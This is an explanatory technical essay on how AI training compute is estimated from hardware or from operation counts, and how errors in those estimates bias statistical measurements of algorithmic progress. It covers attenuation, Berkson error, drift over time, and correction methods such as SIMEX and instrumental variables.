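# Errors in training-compute estimates and their effect on measured AI efficiency trends

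## How training compute is estimated and efficiency trends are fitted

Researchers measure the efficiency of AI training by the training compute a model needs to reach a given level of performance. Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication, used to train the model. Algorithmic progress is the fall in the training compute needed for a fixed level of performance as developers find better architectures and training recipes.

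Algorithmic progress is hard to measure because compute budgets have also grown, and more compute improves a model even when the algorithm stays the same. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), citing earlier work by Sevilla and Roldán, puts the growth for notable models at a factor of about 4.1 a year. Estimating what algorithms contributed means first removing the contribution of scale, which requires a compute figure for every model in the sample. In *Please Report Your Compute*, Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a large public database of AI models, gives this as one reason for developers to disclose their figures. Errors in the figures lead to errors in the measured progress. Suppose two models get the same test score, one released a year after the other, and the records list 3 × 10²³ FLOP for the older and 1 × 10²³ for the newer. That looks like a threefold efficiency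 gain in a year, but if the newer model really took 3 × 10²³, there was no gain.

Most developers of leading models do not publish their training compute. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of disclosure and found that training compute was among the topics they disclosed least about. Of the 34 points available for the resources that go into a model, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic got at most 3 each, and Mistral and Midjourney got none. The average total score also fell from 58 to 40 in a year, but this is limited evidence that disclosure declined, because the index kept only 9 of its 100 indicators unchanged and made some of the others stricter. AI21 Labs provides clearer evidence, as it disclosed 6.00 × 10²³ FLOP for its model in 2024 but gave no figure in 2025.

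So other people estimate. The database of Epoch AI covers more than 3,700 models. Its staff copy a published compute figure where one exists; otherwise they work it out from the hardware and its running time, or count the operations that the model's design requires. (Where they can do neither, they sometimes guess compute from test scores, a practice called benchmark imputation that matters mostly for closed models since GPT-4.)

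Sources differ somewhat on what belongs in the total. Epoch AI's current documentation, *Estimation*, includes pretraining, the long main run on general data, and the pretraining of any existing model that the developer built on. It puts fine-tuning, the later training on narrower data, in a separate column. Epoch AI's older *Epoch Database Guide* defined training compute as pretraining plus fine-tuning. The European Commission (2025), in guidelines that tell developers when the EU's AI Act applies to them, counts more for the largest models. If a developer generates 100 private synthetic samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. The guidelines exclude failed experiments and the training of a parent model that the new one learned to imitate. The figures below leave out fine-tuning and other post-training.

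### Chips, hours and peak speed

The hardware method estimates training compute (C) by multiplying the number of chips (N), the seconds they ran (L), the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second (H), and the utilisation (U), which is the average share of peak speed that the chips reached. In symbols, C = N × L × H × U.

Epoch AI's standard example is ImageGPT, an image model that OpenAI released in 2020. OpenAI wrote that the largest version took roughly 2,500 V100-days, the equivalent of one Nvidia V100 chip running for 2,500 days, or 2.16 × 10⁸ seconds. The V100's data sheet lists 125 trillion FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so at full speed the run would have used 2.7 × 10²² FLOP. Chips run below full speed because they wait for memory and for each other. Epoch AI assumed they averaged 30% of full speed and estimated 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

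Only the chip-days in that calculation came from OpenAI. Epoch AI assumed the 16-bit speed because a large company trained the model in 2020, and assumed 30% because that is typical. Both assumptions are sensible but could be wrong.

Large distributed runs typically reach 30 to 50% utilisation, so choosing the wrong value within that range changes the compute estimate by a factor of 1.7 at most. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* lists a wider range of values, from 10%, one analyst's guess for teams that do not optimise hard, to 75% for a small network on one chip. Assuming 30% would overstate compute threefold for a run at 10% and understate it by a factor of 2.5 for a run at 75%.

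Utilisation has also improved, which is a more awkward problem. The same article lists 25% for OpenAI's GPT-3 of 2020 and 56.5% for Google's later LaMDA. Assuming 30% for both would overestimate GPT-3's training compute by a factor of 1.2 and underestimate LaMDA's by a factor of 1.9 (own calculation). Because this error changes with the model's date, it biases the slope of the trend, and adding more models to the fit does not correct it.

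Uncertainty about number format can cause larger errors. Chips calculate faster with 16-bit numbers than with 32-bit ones, and faster still if the program can use their tensor cores, which are circuits built for multiplying matrices. Data sheets list a separate peak speed for each case, but papers often don't specify which one applies. MedBERT, a medical language model, was trained for one week on one V100, but its paper doesn't specify the number format or whether the training used tensor cores. Epoch AI estimates that these omissions make the training compute uncertain by a factor of 4.

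The gap can be larger across chips in general. Epoch AI averaged the peak speeds of hardware in 35 publications by year, and the 16-bit average was higher than the 32-bit average by a factor of 3 in 2017, 12 in 2018 and 7 in 2020 (own calculation from those averages, which mix different chips). The usual rule of thumb, which is probably right more often than not, is to assume 32-bit for work before 2019 and 16-bit for large corporate models after that. For university models, the software's default settings are a better guide, because the PhD students Epoch AI asked mostly said they had not tried to optimise anything.

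When a paper does not name the chip, Epoch AI recommends using the average speed of the hardware that other papers used in the same year. These averages can change sharply from year to year because they rest on few publications. The 32-bit figure, for example, rises from 9.37 × 10¹² FLOP per second in 2018 to 6.79 × 10¹³ in 2019. Two identical runs on an unnamed chip, one from December 2018 and one from January 2019, would therefore be recorded with compute figures that differ by a factor of about seven (own calculation).

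### Counting the operations

In the counting method, the estimator works out how many additions and multiplications the model performs on one piece of training data, then multiplies by the amount of data. The method doesn't consider the hardware used for training.

In a language model the piece of data is a token, a word or fragment of a word. A parameter is one of the adjustable numbers that make up the model. As a token passes through, the model multiplies each parameter by an incoming value and adds the product to a running sum, which makes two FLOP per parameter. (Some sources count this pair as one operation, a convention that causes trouble mainly with image classifiers.) This is the forward pass, and it ends in a prediction. Training then needs a backward pass, which works out how to change every parameter so as to make the prediction better. Each layer has to calculate how the error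 depends on its own parameters and also how it depends on the layer's inputs, because the layer before needs that second result. Each calculation costs about as much as the forward pass. So the backward pass adds four FLOP per parameter to the forward pass's two, and the sum is the 6 in the usual formula:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens processed, repeats included.

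The European Commission gives an example calculation for an unnamed language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens. The forward passes take 2 × 3.8 × 10⁹ × 3.3 × 10¹² = 2.5 × 10²² FLOP. The backward passes take twice that, 5.0 × 10²² FLOP, for a total of 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. Epoch AI prefers counting operations this way when the inputs are available, because the calculation does not depend on chips, number formats or utilisation.

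The formula is still an approximation, partly because the backward pass does not always take exactly twice as much compute as the forward pass. Epoch AI's table of backward-to-forward ratios runs from 1:1, for networks whose first layer accounts for most of the compute, to 3:1, for some networks trained in small batches. At those extremes, the formula would overestimate compute by a factor of 1.5 or underestimate it by a factor of 1.3 (own calculation).

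The shortcut formula can also be off because some parameters are not used in arithmetic. Epoch AI counted layer by layer the operations in the original 2017 Transformer, the architecture from which today's language models descend. It found 3.1 × 10⁸ FLOP per token for the forward pass and 6.97 × 10¹⁸ FLOP for the whole training run of 300,000 steps with 25,000 tokens each. The shortcut formula, with 2.1 × 10⁸ parameters, gives 9.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, about 1.4 times as much (own calculation). The difference comes from the embedding tables, whose 6.2 × 10⁷ parameters are only used to look up a list of numbers for each word.

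Mistakes about the number of epochs, or full passes over the training data, can matter a great deal to a trend. One of the Commission's examples is a model with 2.6 billion parameters, trained on 61 billion tokens for 164 epochs. That is about 10 trillion tokens in all, which gives 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP. Leaving out the epochs gives 9.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, too low by a factor of 164 (own calculation). The mistake is easy to make. The dataset size in Epoch AI's older guide is the number of distinct data points, without repeats, and for language models it is in words instead of tokens, so it has to be converted before it is used as D in the formula.

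Parameter counts cause fewer problems when the developer describes the architecture, since anyone can then add up the parameters in each layer. Mixture-of-experts models are an exception because they send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, so P should be the number of active parameters. If an eighth of the parameters are active, using the full count overstates compute about eightfold. Many closed models have no published parameter count. According to Stanford CRFM's website *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI scored zero on basic model information, a group of indicators that includes model size.

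Image models need a different count because a convolutional network applies the same small filter at thousands of positions in an image. The FLOP depend on the number of connections, which is far larger than the number of parameters. For a layer with D filters of K × K pixels on an image of H × W pixels and C channels, moving S pixels at a time, the forward pass takes about 2 × K² × H × W × C × D / S² FLOP. The table in Epoch AI's earlier article has this formula, but the worked example beneath it uses H² × W² instead of K² × H × W, and the current documentation repeats the error in its table of layers. In the example, this gives 1.024 × 10¹² FLOP for the layer instead of 1.6 × 10⁸, and makes the compute of the whole network roughly 700 times too high (own calculation). It is unclear whether the error ever affected a database entry. It may not have, because image papers often report the forward-pass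 FLOP and software tools count it reliably.

Epoch AI compared the two methods on a few models whose papers gave enough detail for both, and found that the estimates never differed by more than a factor of 1.7. This agreement supports the methods, but it is weaker evidence about the database as a whole, because papers that allow both calculations are the well-documented ones. The Commission expects developers, who have their own logs, to estimate compute to within 30%.

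### Confidence grades

Epoch AI gives each record one of three labels, each of which stands for a 90% confidence interval. The last column below lists the equivalent standard deviations in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten (own calculation, assuming normally distributed errors in the logarithm of the recorded value).

| Grade | 90% interval | Typical case | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
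| Confident | within 3 times either way | all details reported, or only utilisation assumed | 0.30 |
| Likely | within 10 times | MedBERT, with an unknown number format | 0.61 |
| Speculative | within 31 times | GPT-4, from second-hand reports of its hardware and training time | 0.91 |

The Speculative interval spans a factor of about 1,000, equivalent to more than four years of compute growth at 4.1 times a year (own calculation). An estimate can receive this grade because it relies on leaked information or because the developer gives only vague figures, such as "months" of training or "trillions" of data points.

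Epoch AI gives each record one confidence grade for training compute, parameters and dataset size together, and bases it on the most uncertain of the recorded values. If a developer publishes its exact training compute and parameter count but says almost nothing about its data, and Epoch AI records a rough guess at the dataset size, the whole entry is graded Speculative. Even the Confident grade covers both figures copied from a paper, which may be nearly exact, and estimates that could be off by a factor of 3. The grades therefore tend to overstate the error when researchers use them as error bars on compute.

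The meaning of the confidence labels has also changed. Under the older guide, a record was Confident if the estimator had made no significant assumptions, Likely if some inputs were assumptions, and Speculative if several assumptions could be wrong. The 90% intervals date from June 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, which has no entry about regrading older records. Users should probably not apply the intervals to data from before that date.

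### From compute figures to a rate of progress

Once every model has a compute figure, there are three ways to estimate the yearly rate of efficiency improvement. All three use effective compute, which is actual training compute multiplied by the accumulated gain from better algorithms. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) writes this gain as a multiplier A, so a model trained with compute C has effective compute A × C. If A triples in a year, a developer can reach last year's performance with a third of last year's compute.

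Researchers often express the rate as a halving time, the time in which algorithmic progress halves the compute needed. For a yearly factor f, the halving time in months is

12 × ln 2 / ln f

With f = 3, the halving time is 12 × 0.693 / 1.099, or 7.6 months. It is 12 months with f = 2 and 3.6 months with f = 10. Many sources call this quantity the doubling time of effective compute, which can mislead because the halving time reflects only algorithmic progress, while effective compute also grows with actual compute. If algorithms improve by a factor of 3 a year and actual compute grows by a factor of 4.1, the effective compute of leading models grows by a factor of 12.3 a year and doubles every 3.3 months (own calculation).

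The most direct use of the definition is to regress performance on compute and date together:

performance = a + b × log₁₀ C + c × t

Here b is the gain in score from ten times more compute, and c is the gain from one year of newer algorithms at the same compute. Dividing c by b gives the algorithmic progress per year in orders of magnitude. To use invented numbers, if ten times more compute adds 10 points and a year of newer algorithms adds 5, that year is equivalent to half an order of magnitude of compute, or a factor of 3.2. This ratio depends heavily on b, and random error in the compute figures shrinks b towards zero, an effect called attenuation. More fundamentally, compute has risen so steadily that a model's date nearly predicts its compute, so the regression has little information for separating their effects. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests that compute may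 explain most of what earlier studies credited to the passing of time. By its extrapolation, two innovations could account for the majority of algorithmic progress between 2017 and 2023: the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of network, to Transformers, and a later rebalancing of model size against data. The benefit of both grows with scale. If that is right, c includes some of the effect of compute, and better compute figures alone would not correct it.

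A researcher can also hold performance fixed and regress compute on date. They choose a score on some test, collect the models that reach about that score, and fit a line through the logarithm of their training compute against release date. If the line falls by half an order of magnitude a year, the compute needed to reach that score falls by a factor of about 3.2 a year. Because compute is the outcome variable, random errors in the estimates scatter the points around the line, which makes the slope less certain but does not shrink it. The method's weakness is its sample, which may have only a handful of models at any one score because few developers set out to match an old one. The researcher also has to decide how close to the chosen score a model must come. Wastefully trained models count as much as efficient ones, so the line describes the typical model at that score and may be a poor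 guide to the most efficient ones.

For each level of performance, the third approach compares the training compute of the first model to reach it with the lowest compute any later model has used to do the same. In another invented example, if the first model needed 10²⁴ FLOP and one released 18 months later needed 10²³, compute fell by a factor of about 4.6 a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses direct comparisons like this as a sanity check on its estimates of algorithmic progress. It also makes the reverse comparison, tracking how capability rises over time among models trained with about the same compute. Searching for the minimum requires no regression or assumed functional form, but it can select models whose compute was underestimated as well as models that used little compute. An underestimate that sets a record also remains the minimum until a later model's estimate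 falls below it.

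## How errors in compute change a fitted trend

When researchers regress performance on compute and date, they attribute to algorithms any improvement that compute does not explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to the Solow residual, the part of economic growth that economists cannot trace to more capital or labour and so attribute to technology. Errors in the inputs also affect the residual. Random errors in the compute figures weaken the measured link between compute and performance, so the regression attributes some of compute's effect to the date and overstates the rate of algorithmic progress.

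### Attenuation

Errors in compute estimates can make a fitted trend too flat, an effect called attenuation. For example, a plot might show the test scores of many models released in the same month against their recorded compute, where ten times more compute really adds 10 points. A model can have a high recorded value because its developer used a lot of compute or because someone overestimated it. The models at the right of the plot therefore include more than their share of overestimates, and they score worse than their recorded compute would suggest. The models at the left include more than their share of underestimates, and they score better than expected. As a result, a line fitted through all the points rises by less than 10 points for each tenfold increase in recorded compute.

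The simplest case is classical error, which is independent of the true value and added to it. If V is the variance of true log compute and E the variance of the errors, the fitted slope is on average the true slope times

λ = V / (V + E)

This is the reliability ratio, the share of the recorded variation that is real. With V = 1 and E = 0.37, λ is 0.73, and the fitted slope in the example is 7.3 points instead of 10. *Measurement error in time-series analysis*, a simulation study from epidemiology, gives the formula as a well-documented result for regressions with one explanatory variable. *STRATOS guidance document on measurement error and misclassification of variables* (Keogh, Shaw and colleagues, 2020) explains the basic theory at length for epidemiologists, who work with error-prone measurements of diet and pollution. Collecting data on more models does not remove the bias, which remains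 even in an infinite sample (*Errors-in-variables Modeling of Personalized Treatment-Response Trajectories*, 2019).

Adding the date to the regression increases the attenuation. In a sample covering ten years, most of the variation in compute comes from its rapid growth, and errors are small by comparison. But compute rose together with the date, so once the date is included, the regression estimates the effect of compute only from differences among models of the same date. Suppose compute grows 4.2 times a year, release dates have a standard deviation of three years, and compute has a standard deviation of one order of magnitude among models of the same date. With E = 0.37, errors are 8% of all the recorded variation but 27% of the variation at a given date (own calculation). The second share determines the attenuation, so λ below always refers to a given date.

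### The effect on measured progress

Write x for the logarithm (base 10) of true compute and t for the date in years, so that the regression is again performance = a + b·x + c·t, and true algorithmic progress is g = c/b. Suppose the models scatter around a compute trend that rises by δ orders of magnitude a year:

x = x₀ + δ·t + u

where u has variance V. The database contains w = x + e, where e is classical error with variance E. A researcher who has only w and t can do no better, with a linear formula, than to guess that true compute lies part of the way from the trend to the recorded value:

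best guess of x = λ·w + (1 − λ)·(x₀ + δ·t)

Putting this guess into the performance equation and collecting terms gives the slopes that the regression will find on average. The slope on recorded compute is λb. The slope on the date is c + (1 − λ)bδ, because the trend in compute now appears in the date term. Dividing the second slope by the first gives measured progress, g′:

g′ = (g + δ)/λ − δ, or g′ + δ = (g + δ)/λ

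Since λ is below 1, measured progress is too high whenever g + δ, the growth of effective compute, is positive.

Suppose true progress is 3 times a year (g = 0.477) and compute grows 4.2 times a year (δ = 0.623), close to the 4.1 times that Sevilla and Roldán found for notable models. With b = 10 points, c is 4.77 points. The scores of typical models then rise by 11.0 points a year, of which 6.23 come from compute and 4.77 from algorithms. With λ = 0.73, the fitted slopes are 7.30 points for compute and 6.45 for the date. The yearly total is still 11.0, so the regression would forecast the typical future model quite well as long as compute keeps to its trend. But it assigns 59% of the gain to algorithms instead of 43%, and measured progress is 7.7 times a year instead of 3 (own calculation).

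With the same error, the fit would show the compute needed for a given score falling by a factor of 1.7 a year even if algorithms had not improved.

The formula above can also be derived from Whitfill (2025), *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, which analyzes the bias that arises when labs choose their compute based on how good their algorithms are. Labs with better algorithms might train larger models because their engineers are better overall, or smaller ones because they are already ahead. Whitfill's theorem expresses the resulting bias through the covariance between the recorded input and the unobserved part of algorithmic quality. Overestimating a model's compute has the same effect on the data as the model having worse algorithms than its date would suggest, so classical error is the case in which that covariance equals −E. Substituting −E into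 Whitfill's formula gives the same result (own calculation).

The derivation assumes that compute and algorithms make separate, additive contributions. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls the additive model misspecified because past innovations have mostly favoured large training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* adds that when an innovation's benefit depends on scale, the measured rate depends on which older model is used for comparison, and can appear unbounded with one and zero with another. The derived formula therefore shows how much compute errors distort the standard calculation, but not whether that calculation is appropriate.

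### How large the bias is

The table below applies the formula to error sizes taken from Epoch AI's confidence grades, with true progress of 3 times a year and compute growth of 4.2 times a year. For Confident records it uses a standard deviation of 0.29 orders of magnitude, which corresponds to exactly threefold, instead of the rounded 0.30. The calculation assumes that every model in the sample has the same grade and that all the errors are classical.

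| True spread at a given date (orders of magnitude) | Grade of all models | λ | Measured progress per year | Halving time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| any | no error | 1.00 | 3.0 times | 7.6 |
| 1 | Confident | 0.92 | 3.7 times | 6.3 |
| 1 | Likely | 0.73 | 7.7 times | 4.1 |
| 1 | Speculative | 0.55 | 24 times | 2.6 |
| 2 | Confident | 0.98 | 3.2 times | 7.2 |
| 2 | Likely | 0.92 | 3.8 times | 6.2 |
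| 2 | Speculative | 0.83 | 5.0 times | 5.1 |

*(Own calculation.)*

The spread of true compute in a sample matters as much as the errors. When the spread doubles from one order of magnitude to two, errors make up a smaller share of the variation in recorded compute, and a sample of Likely records does about as well as a sample of Confident records with the narrower spread. This is because a sample with both small academic models and very large commercial ones in each year shows the effect of compute clearly, even when the records are inaccurate.

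*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) covers language models published between 2012 and 2023. About 80% of those with known training compute lie between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP. If the logarithms are roughly normal, that range corresponds to a standard deviation of 1.7 orders of magnitude, but this includes the growth in compute over the period. Assuming that publication dates have a standard deviation of two years, which is a guess, and that compute doubled every six months, the rate the paper cites, about 1.2 orders of magnitude remain at a given date (own calculation). The remainder still includes the errors in the records, so the rows for a spread of one probably fit a sample like this better.

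Errors in compute distort the fitted trend more when a sample includes only the leading models of each year, because those models have similar compute almost by definition. If their compute has a spread of half an order of magnitude, the fitted trend would be 7.0 times a year even if every record were rated Confident (own calculation). That is nearly as far off as the trend from Likely records in the broader sample.

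Real samples also mix grades, and the poor records cause most of the distortion because the variance grows with the square of the error. Suppose 70% of the models are Confident, 20% Likely and 10% Speculative, with a spread of one. Measured progress is then 5.2 times a year. The Speculative models account for 38% of the error variance, and dropping them lowers measured progress to 4.4 times a year (own calculation). But many such records belong to closed models at the top of the range, so a sample without them may have a smaller true spread.

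These figures probably exaggerate the bias for well-documented models, because the grades tend to overstate the errors in compute. Some of the errors are also non-classical, and the difference is large enough to treat separately.

### Filled-in values and Berkson error

People estimating compute often fill in a typical value for a figure the developer did not disclose, such as utilisation. Suppose they assign 30% to a group of runs whose true utilisation varies around that value. The recorded compute leaves out this variation, so the error is independent of the recorded value. Statisticians call this Berkson error, after Joseph Berkson, who described it in 1950.

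It has no effect on the average slope. True compute is now x = w + e, with e independent of w and t, and the performance equation becomes

performance = a + b·w + c·t + b·e

The error leaves both slopes at their true values and only adds scatter around the fitted plane. *Measurement error in time-series analysis* describes a case from radon research in which people without their own measurement were assigned the average for their area. If the averages are exact and exposure varies by the same amount within every area, the coefficient in a simple linear regression is unbiased.

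The condition on the averages is hard to meet because the filled-in value must be right on average (in logarithms) for the models that receive it, whatever their recorded compute and date. If it is wrong by the same factor for all of them, only the intercept moves. If the largest runs use their chips most efficiently, the error rises with recorded compute, which makes the fitted compute slope too steep and measured progress too low.

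Classical errors come from other sources, such as a wrong chip count in a leak, a misread table or a training time rounded by a journalist. They add variation to the recorded values that is not present in true compute. Epoch AI's grades show how large an error may be, but not whether it is classical or Berkson. An estimator who records a best guess based on all the evidence, including what is typical for models of that date, will make mostly Berkson errors, whereas one who multiplies together whatever numbers a paper or rumour supplies will make mostly classical errors. The documentation describes both practices. If the errors of Likely records were half classical and half Berkson by variance, with a true spread of one, measured progress would be 5.3 times a year instead of 7.7 (own calculation). The table above therefore gives an upper estimate of the bias for each grade, and the lower estimate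 is zero, which applies if the error is purely Berkson.

Compute guessed from test scores fits neither description, because its error depends on the very performance that the regression is trying to explain.

### Compute as the outcome

Regressing log compute on date at a fixed level of performance avoids attenuation, but errors in compute can still make the estimated trend much less precise. Suppose nine models reach the same score, with releases evenly spaced over four years, and the compute required truly falls by a factor of 3 each year. If the models' true compute scatters around the trend line with a standard deviation of 0.4 orders of magnitude, the standard error of the slope is 0.10 orders of magnitude a year, and two standard errors either way give a range of 1.9 to 4.8 times a year. If all nine records are Likely, the standard error rises to 0.19 and the range widens to 1.3 to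 7.1 times a year (own calculation). The estimate is unbiased as long as the researcher chooses the models by score and not for their low recorded compute, but a single fit could easily give 2 or 6 times a year.

### Errors that drift with the date

An error whose average changes over time biases both regressions. Suppose recorded compute rises by d orders of magnitude a year relative to true compute. A negative d means that the records understate the compute of recent models more than that of old ones. In the regression on compute and date, the date slope absorbs this false trend, so measured progress becomes g − d. In the regression of compute on date at fixed performance, recorded compute falls by g − d a year, while true compute falls by g. Comparing an old model directly with a new one that has the same score also gives g − d.

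Measured compute growth shifts by the same amount in the opposite direction, to δ + d, so the growth of effective compute, which is the sum of the two, stays correct. Drift therefore changes only how the gains are divided between compute and efficiency, whereas classical error also increases the sum.

Utilisation rose by a factor of about 2.3 from GPT-3 to LaMDA. If the whole field had improved by that much over two years while estimators kept assuming 30%, recorded compute would have grown too slowly by a factor of 1.5 a year, and true progress of 3 times a year would appear as 4.5 times in every design (own calculation). The field almost certainly did not improve that much as a whole, since one pair of models is a poor guide to hundreds. But a modest error shared by all recent models can change a fitted trend more than large independent errors, such as a tenfold error in a single record,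 which may be invisible in a fit to 200 models.

If estimators understate the compute used to train older models, for example by forgetting that the developers of those models trained on the same data many times, efficiency progress looks slower than it was. If they understate the compute for newer models, progress looks faster than it was.

### Revising one model

A developer sometimes publishes a figure that contradicts an earlier estimate, and the question is then how far the trend moves. For a straight line fitted to log compute against date, there is an exact answer. If the value for model k changes by Δ orders of magnitude, the slope changes by

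Δ × (t_k − t̄) / Σ(t_i − t̄)²

where t_k is the model's date, t̄ the average date, and the sum runs over all models in the fit. The multiplier on Δ is the model's leverage on the slope. It is zero for a model released at the average date and largest for the oldest and the newest.

In the example of nine models over four years, the squared distances from the average date add up to 15. If the newest model actually used 3 times the recorded compute, its Δ is 0.477. Its distance from the average date is two years, so the slope changes by 0.477 × 2 / 15 = 0.064 orders of magnitude a year, and measured progress falls from 3.0 to 2.6 times a year. A tenfold correction would bring it down to 2.2. The same corrections to the fifth model, in the middle, would change the height of the line but not its slope. If the fit had only the oldest and newest models, the threefold correction would reduce measured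 progress to 2.3 times a year (own calculation).

The effects of several revisions add up, so the formula also covers a change of method that affects many records. If each record changes by d times its date, the effects add up to exactly d, which matches the drift result. The formula also gives a reason to check sources at both ends of the period first when time is limited.

In a regression of performance on compute and date, revising a compute figure changes an explanatory variable and therefore both slopes, so the researcher has to fit the model again.

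### Why resampling does not remove the bias

Researchers usually calculate an interval for their rate of progress with the bootstrap. They draw a new sample of the same size from their own models, at random and with replacement, refit the trend, and repeat this, typically a hundred times or more. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, used 100 resamples to get a halving time of nine months for image classifiers, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months. Ho and colleagues did the same for language models and found 8.4 months, with an interval of 4.5 to 14.3.

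The bootstrap measures how much the answer depends on which models are in the sample. Every resample contains the same wrong compute figures in roughly the same proportions, so every refit has the same λ. The intervals therefore centre on the biased value and narrow around it as the sample grows. With 200 models with Likely records, a compute spread of one order of magnitude, and scores that scatter by 5 points around the true relationship, the 95% interval for the compute slope would be about 6.4 to 8.2 points per order of magnitude, when the true slope is 10. Even if the yearly total of 11.0 points were known exactly, the corresponding range for progress would be 5 to 12 times a year, which excludes the true value of 3 (own calculation).

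Ho and colleagues rightly say that their estimates are noisy and their intervals wide partly because papers omit parameter counts and other details. Noise in an explanatory variable also moves the centre of the interval.

Redrawing compute values to carry their uncertainty through to the fitted trend makes the estimate worse. In this procedure, an analyst draws a new value for each model from the 90% interval around its record, refits the trend, and repeats. If the errors are classical, each draw adds a second error to the one already in the record. With Likely records and a spread of one, the average fitted trend would go from 7.7 times a year to about 20 times a year (own calculation). If the errors are of the Berkson kind and the analyst draws values without regard to performance, the procedure introduces attenuation where there was none.

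### Corrections

All the corrections need information from outside the sample. *Estimation in linear errors-in-variables models with unknown error distribution* (2018) explains that when true values and errors both follow normal distributions, the error variance can be estimated only from auxiliary data. The spread of the recorded values gives only the sum V + E.

**Solving for g.** If λ is known, the main result can be turned round:

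g = λ(g′ + δ) − δ

The researcher reads V + E from the scatter of recorded compute around its trend, assumes a value for E, and calculates λ = 1 − E/(V + E). The corrected efficiency trend is very sensitive to E. In the fit that showed 7.7 times a year, the recorded spread was 1.17 orders of magnitude. Assuming errors of 0.61 orders of magnitude recovers the true rate of 3.0 times a year. Assuming 0.29, as for Confident records, gives 6.2, and assuming 0.91, as for Speculative ones, gives 0.95, which would mean that algorithms had got slightly worse (own calculation). The compute trend δ must also come from the sample, because the published rate for leading models may differ.

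Erdil and Besiroglu's fit is an example of a milder correction. They found a slope of 0.159 for each year and 0.154 for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute, and the ratio of the two corresponds to progress of 2.8 times a year. Most of their papers did not report total compute, so they worked it out from architecture, dataset size and epochs, which should keep the errors fairly small. Assuming λ = 0.9 and compute growth of 4.2 times a year, corrected progress would be about 2.2 times a year (own calculation). This is approximate because their model is not quite linear. The corrected rate is well inside their interval.

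Regression calibration gives the same result by replacing each recorded value with the best guess of true compute and then fitting as usual. *Systematic review of statistical approaches to quantify, or correct for, measurement error*, a review from nutrition research, warns that the calibration has to include all the important covariates. For AI models, that means including the date. Pulling every record towards the overall average, instead of towards the trend for its year, would raise the compute estimates for old models and lower them for new ones, creating an error that drifts over time.

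In experimental scaling studies, researchers train models of many sizes with the same algorithm and know the inputs exactly. Dividing an observed slope by an experimental one gives λ only if input errors explain the whole difference between them. Whitfill compares an experimental exponent on training data of about 0.37 with the 0.04 that Ho and colleagues estimated, and concludes, as a first pass, that their rate of progress is about nine times too high. If errors in the data counts were the whole explanation, λ would be 0.11 and the errors would have to be 2.9 times as large as the true spread (own calculation). With a true spread of one order of magnitude, that is about three times the standard deviation of a Speculative record, which is hard to believe for published models, so other causes must account for most of the gap. Whitfill suspects selection, while Ho and colleagues think that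 most of their models fall in a range of compute where a steep scaling law and a shallow one look alike.

The compute-only fit by Ho and colleagues, the closest of their models to the linear regression above, needs similar caution. It gave an exponent of 0.004 and a halving time of 1 to 5 months. Severe attenuation would produce a tiny compute slope and implausibly fast progress like these. But this fit also predicted held-out models far worse than their other fits did, with an average squared error of about 0.72 against 0.05. Ho and colleagues attribute the poor results to the formula, which ignores the balance between parameters and data, and that seems a better explanation than attenuation.

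**Deming regression.** Ordinary regression minimises the vertical distances between the points and the line. Deming regression allows for error in both variables and needs the ratio of the two error variances. To use it here, an analyst would first remove the time trend from both compute and performance, then fit the line to what is left. The performance variance is hard to set because it has to include both test noise and the variation among models of the same date and compute, which arises partly because their algorithms differ. Suppose the total scatter in the scores is 5 points, of which test noise accounts for 2. An analyst who enters 2 will get a compute slope of 11.9 instead of 10 and find progress of 2.0 times a year instead of 3 (own calculation, with Likely records and a spread of one).

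In **simulation-extrapolation (SIMEX)**, the analyst adds artificial error to the compute figures, refits the model many times, and records the average slope. After doing this for several amounts of added error, the analyst fits a curve to the average slopes and extends it back to zero total error. In the running example, the compute slope is 7.3 with the original records, 5.8 after adding as much error variance as the records already contain, and 4.7 after adding twice as much. A quadratic curve through those points reaches 9.4 at zero error, which gives progress of 3.5 times a year. A straight line through the first two points reaches 8.9 (own calculation).

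According to *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation*, both methods in its title need only an assumed error variance, which can come from the literature or from experts. Simulation-extrapolation (SIMEX) has the advantage of working with any model that can be refitted, including the nonlinear scaling laws used for language models, where the bias has no simple formula. It can also add a different amount of error to each record, depending on the record's grade. But SIMEX as usually applied treats the errors as classical, so it would overcorrect if they were partly Berkson.

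**A second estimate as an instrument.** Suppose each model has two compute estimates with independent errors, w₁ from chips and hours and w₂ from counting operations. After removing the time trend from everything, the covariance between w₁ and w₂ contains no error variance, because errors that are independent of each other cancel out on average. The slope

b = cov(performance, w₂) / cov(w₁, w₂)

is then free of attenuation in a large sample, and nobody has to assume an error variance. Dividing cov(w₁, w₂) by the variance of w₁ also gives λ, which the analyst could use to check the grades.

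The correction assumes that the errors in the two estimates are independent, but estimates that rely on the same leaked document share its mistakes. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the corrected fit in the running example would still give 4.8 times a year (own calculation). Only well-documented papers allow both calculations, so the instrument is available mainly where it is least needed. A second estimate also doesn't correct the bias that arises when labs choose compute to suit their algorithms. For that, Whitfill suggests looking for something that changes how much compute a lab gets without affecting the quality of its algorithms. Such an instrument would correct both problems if it were also unrelated to the errors in the records, but good candidates are hard to think of.

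**A Bayesian model with unobserved true compute.** The analyst treats each AI model's true compute as unknown and estimates it along with the slopes. The Bayesian model has three parts, which describe how performance depends on true compute and date, how recorded compute depends on true compute, and how true compute is distributed. Each record can have its own error size and mixture of classical and Berkson error. The second part of the *STRATOS guidance document*, by Shaw, Gustafson and colleagues, covers this approach among the more complex methods.

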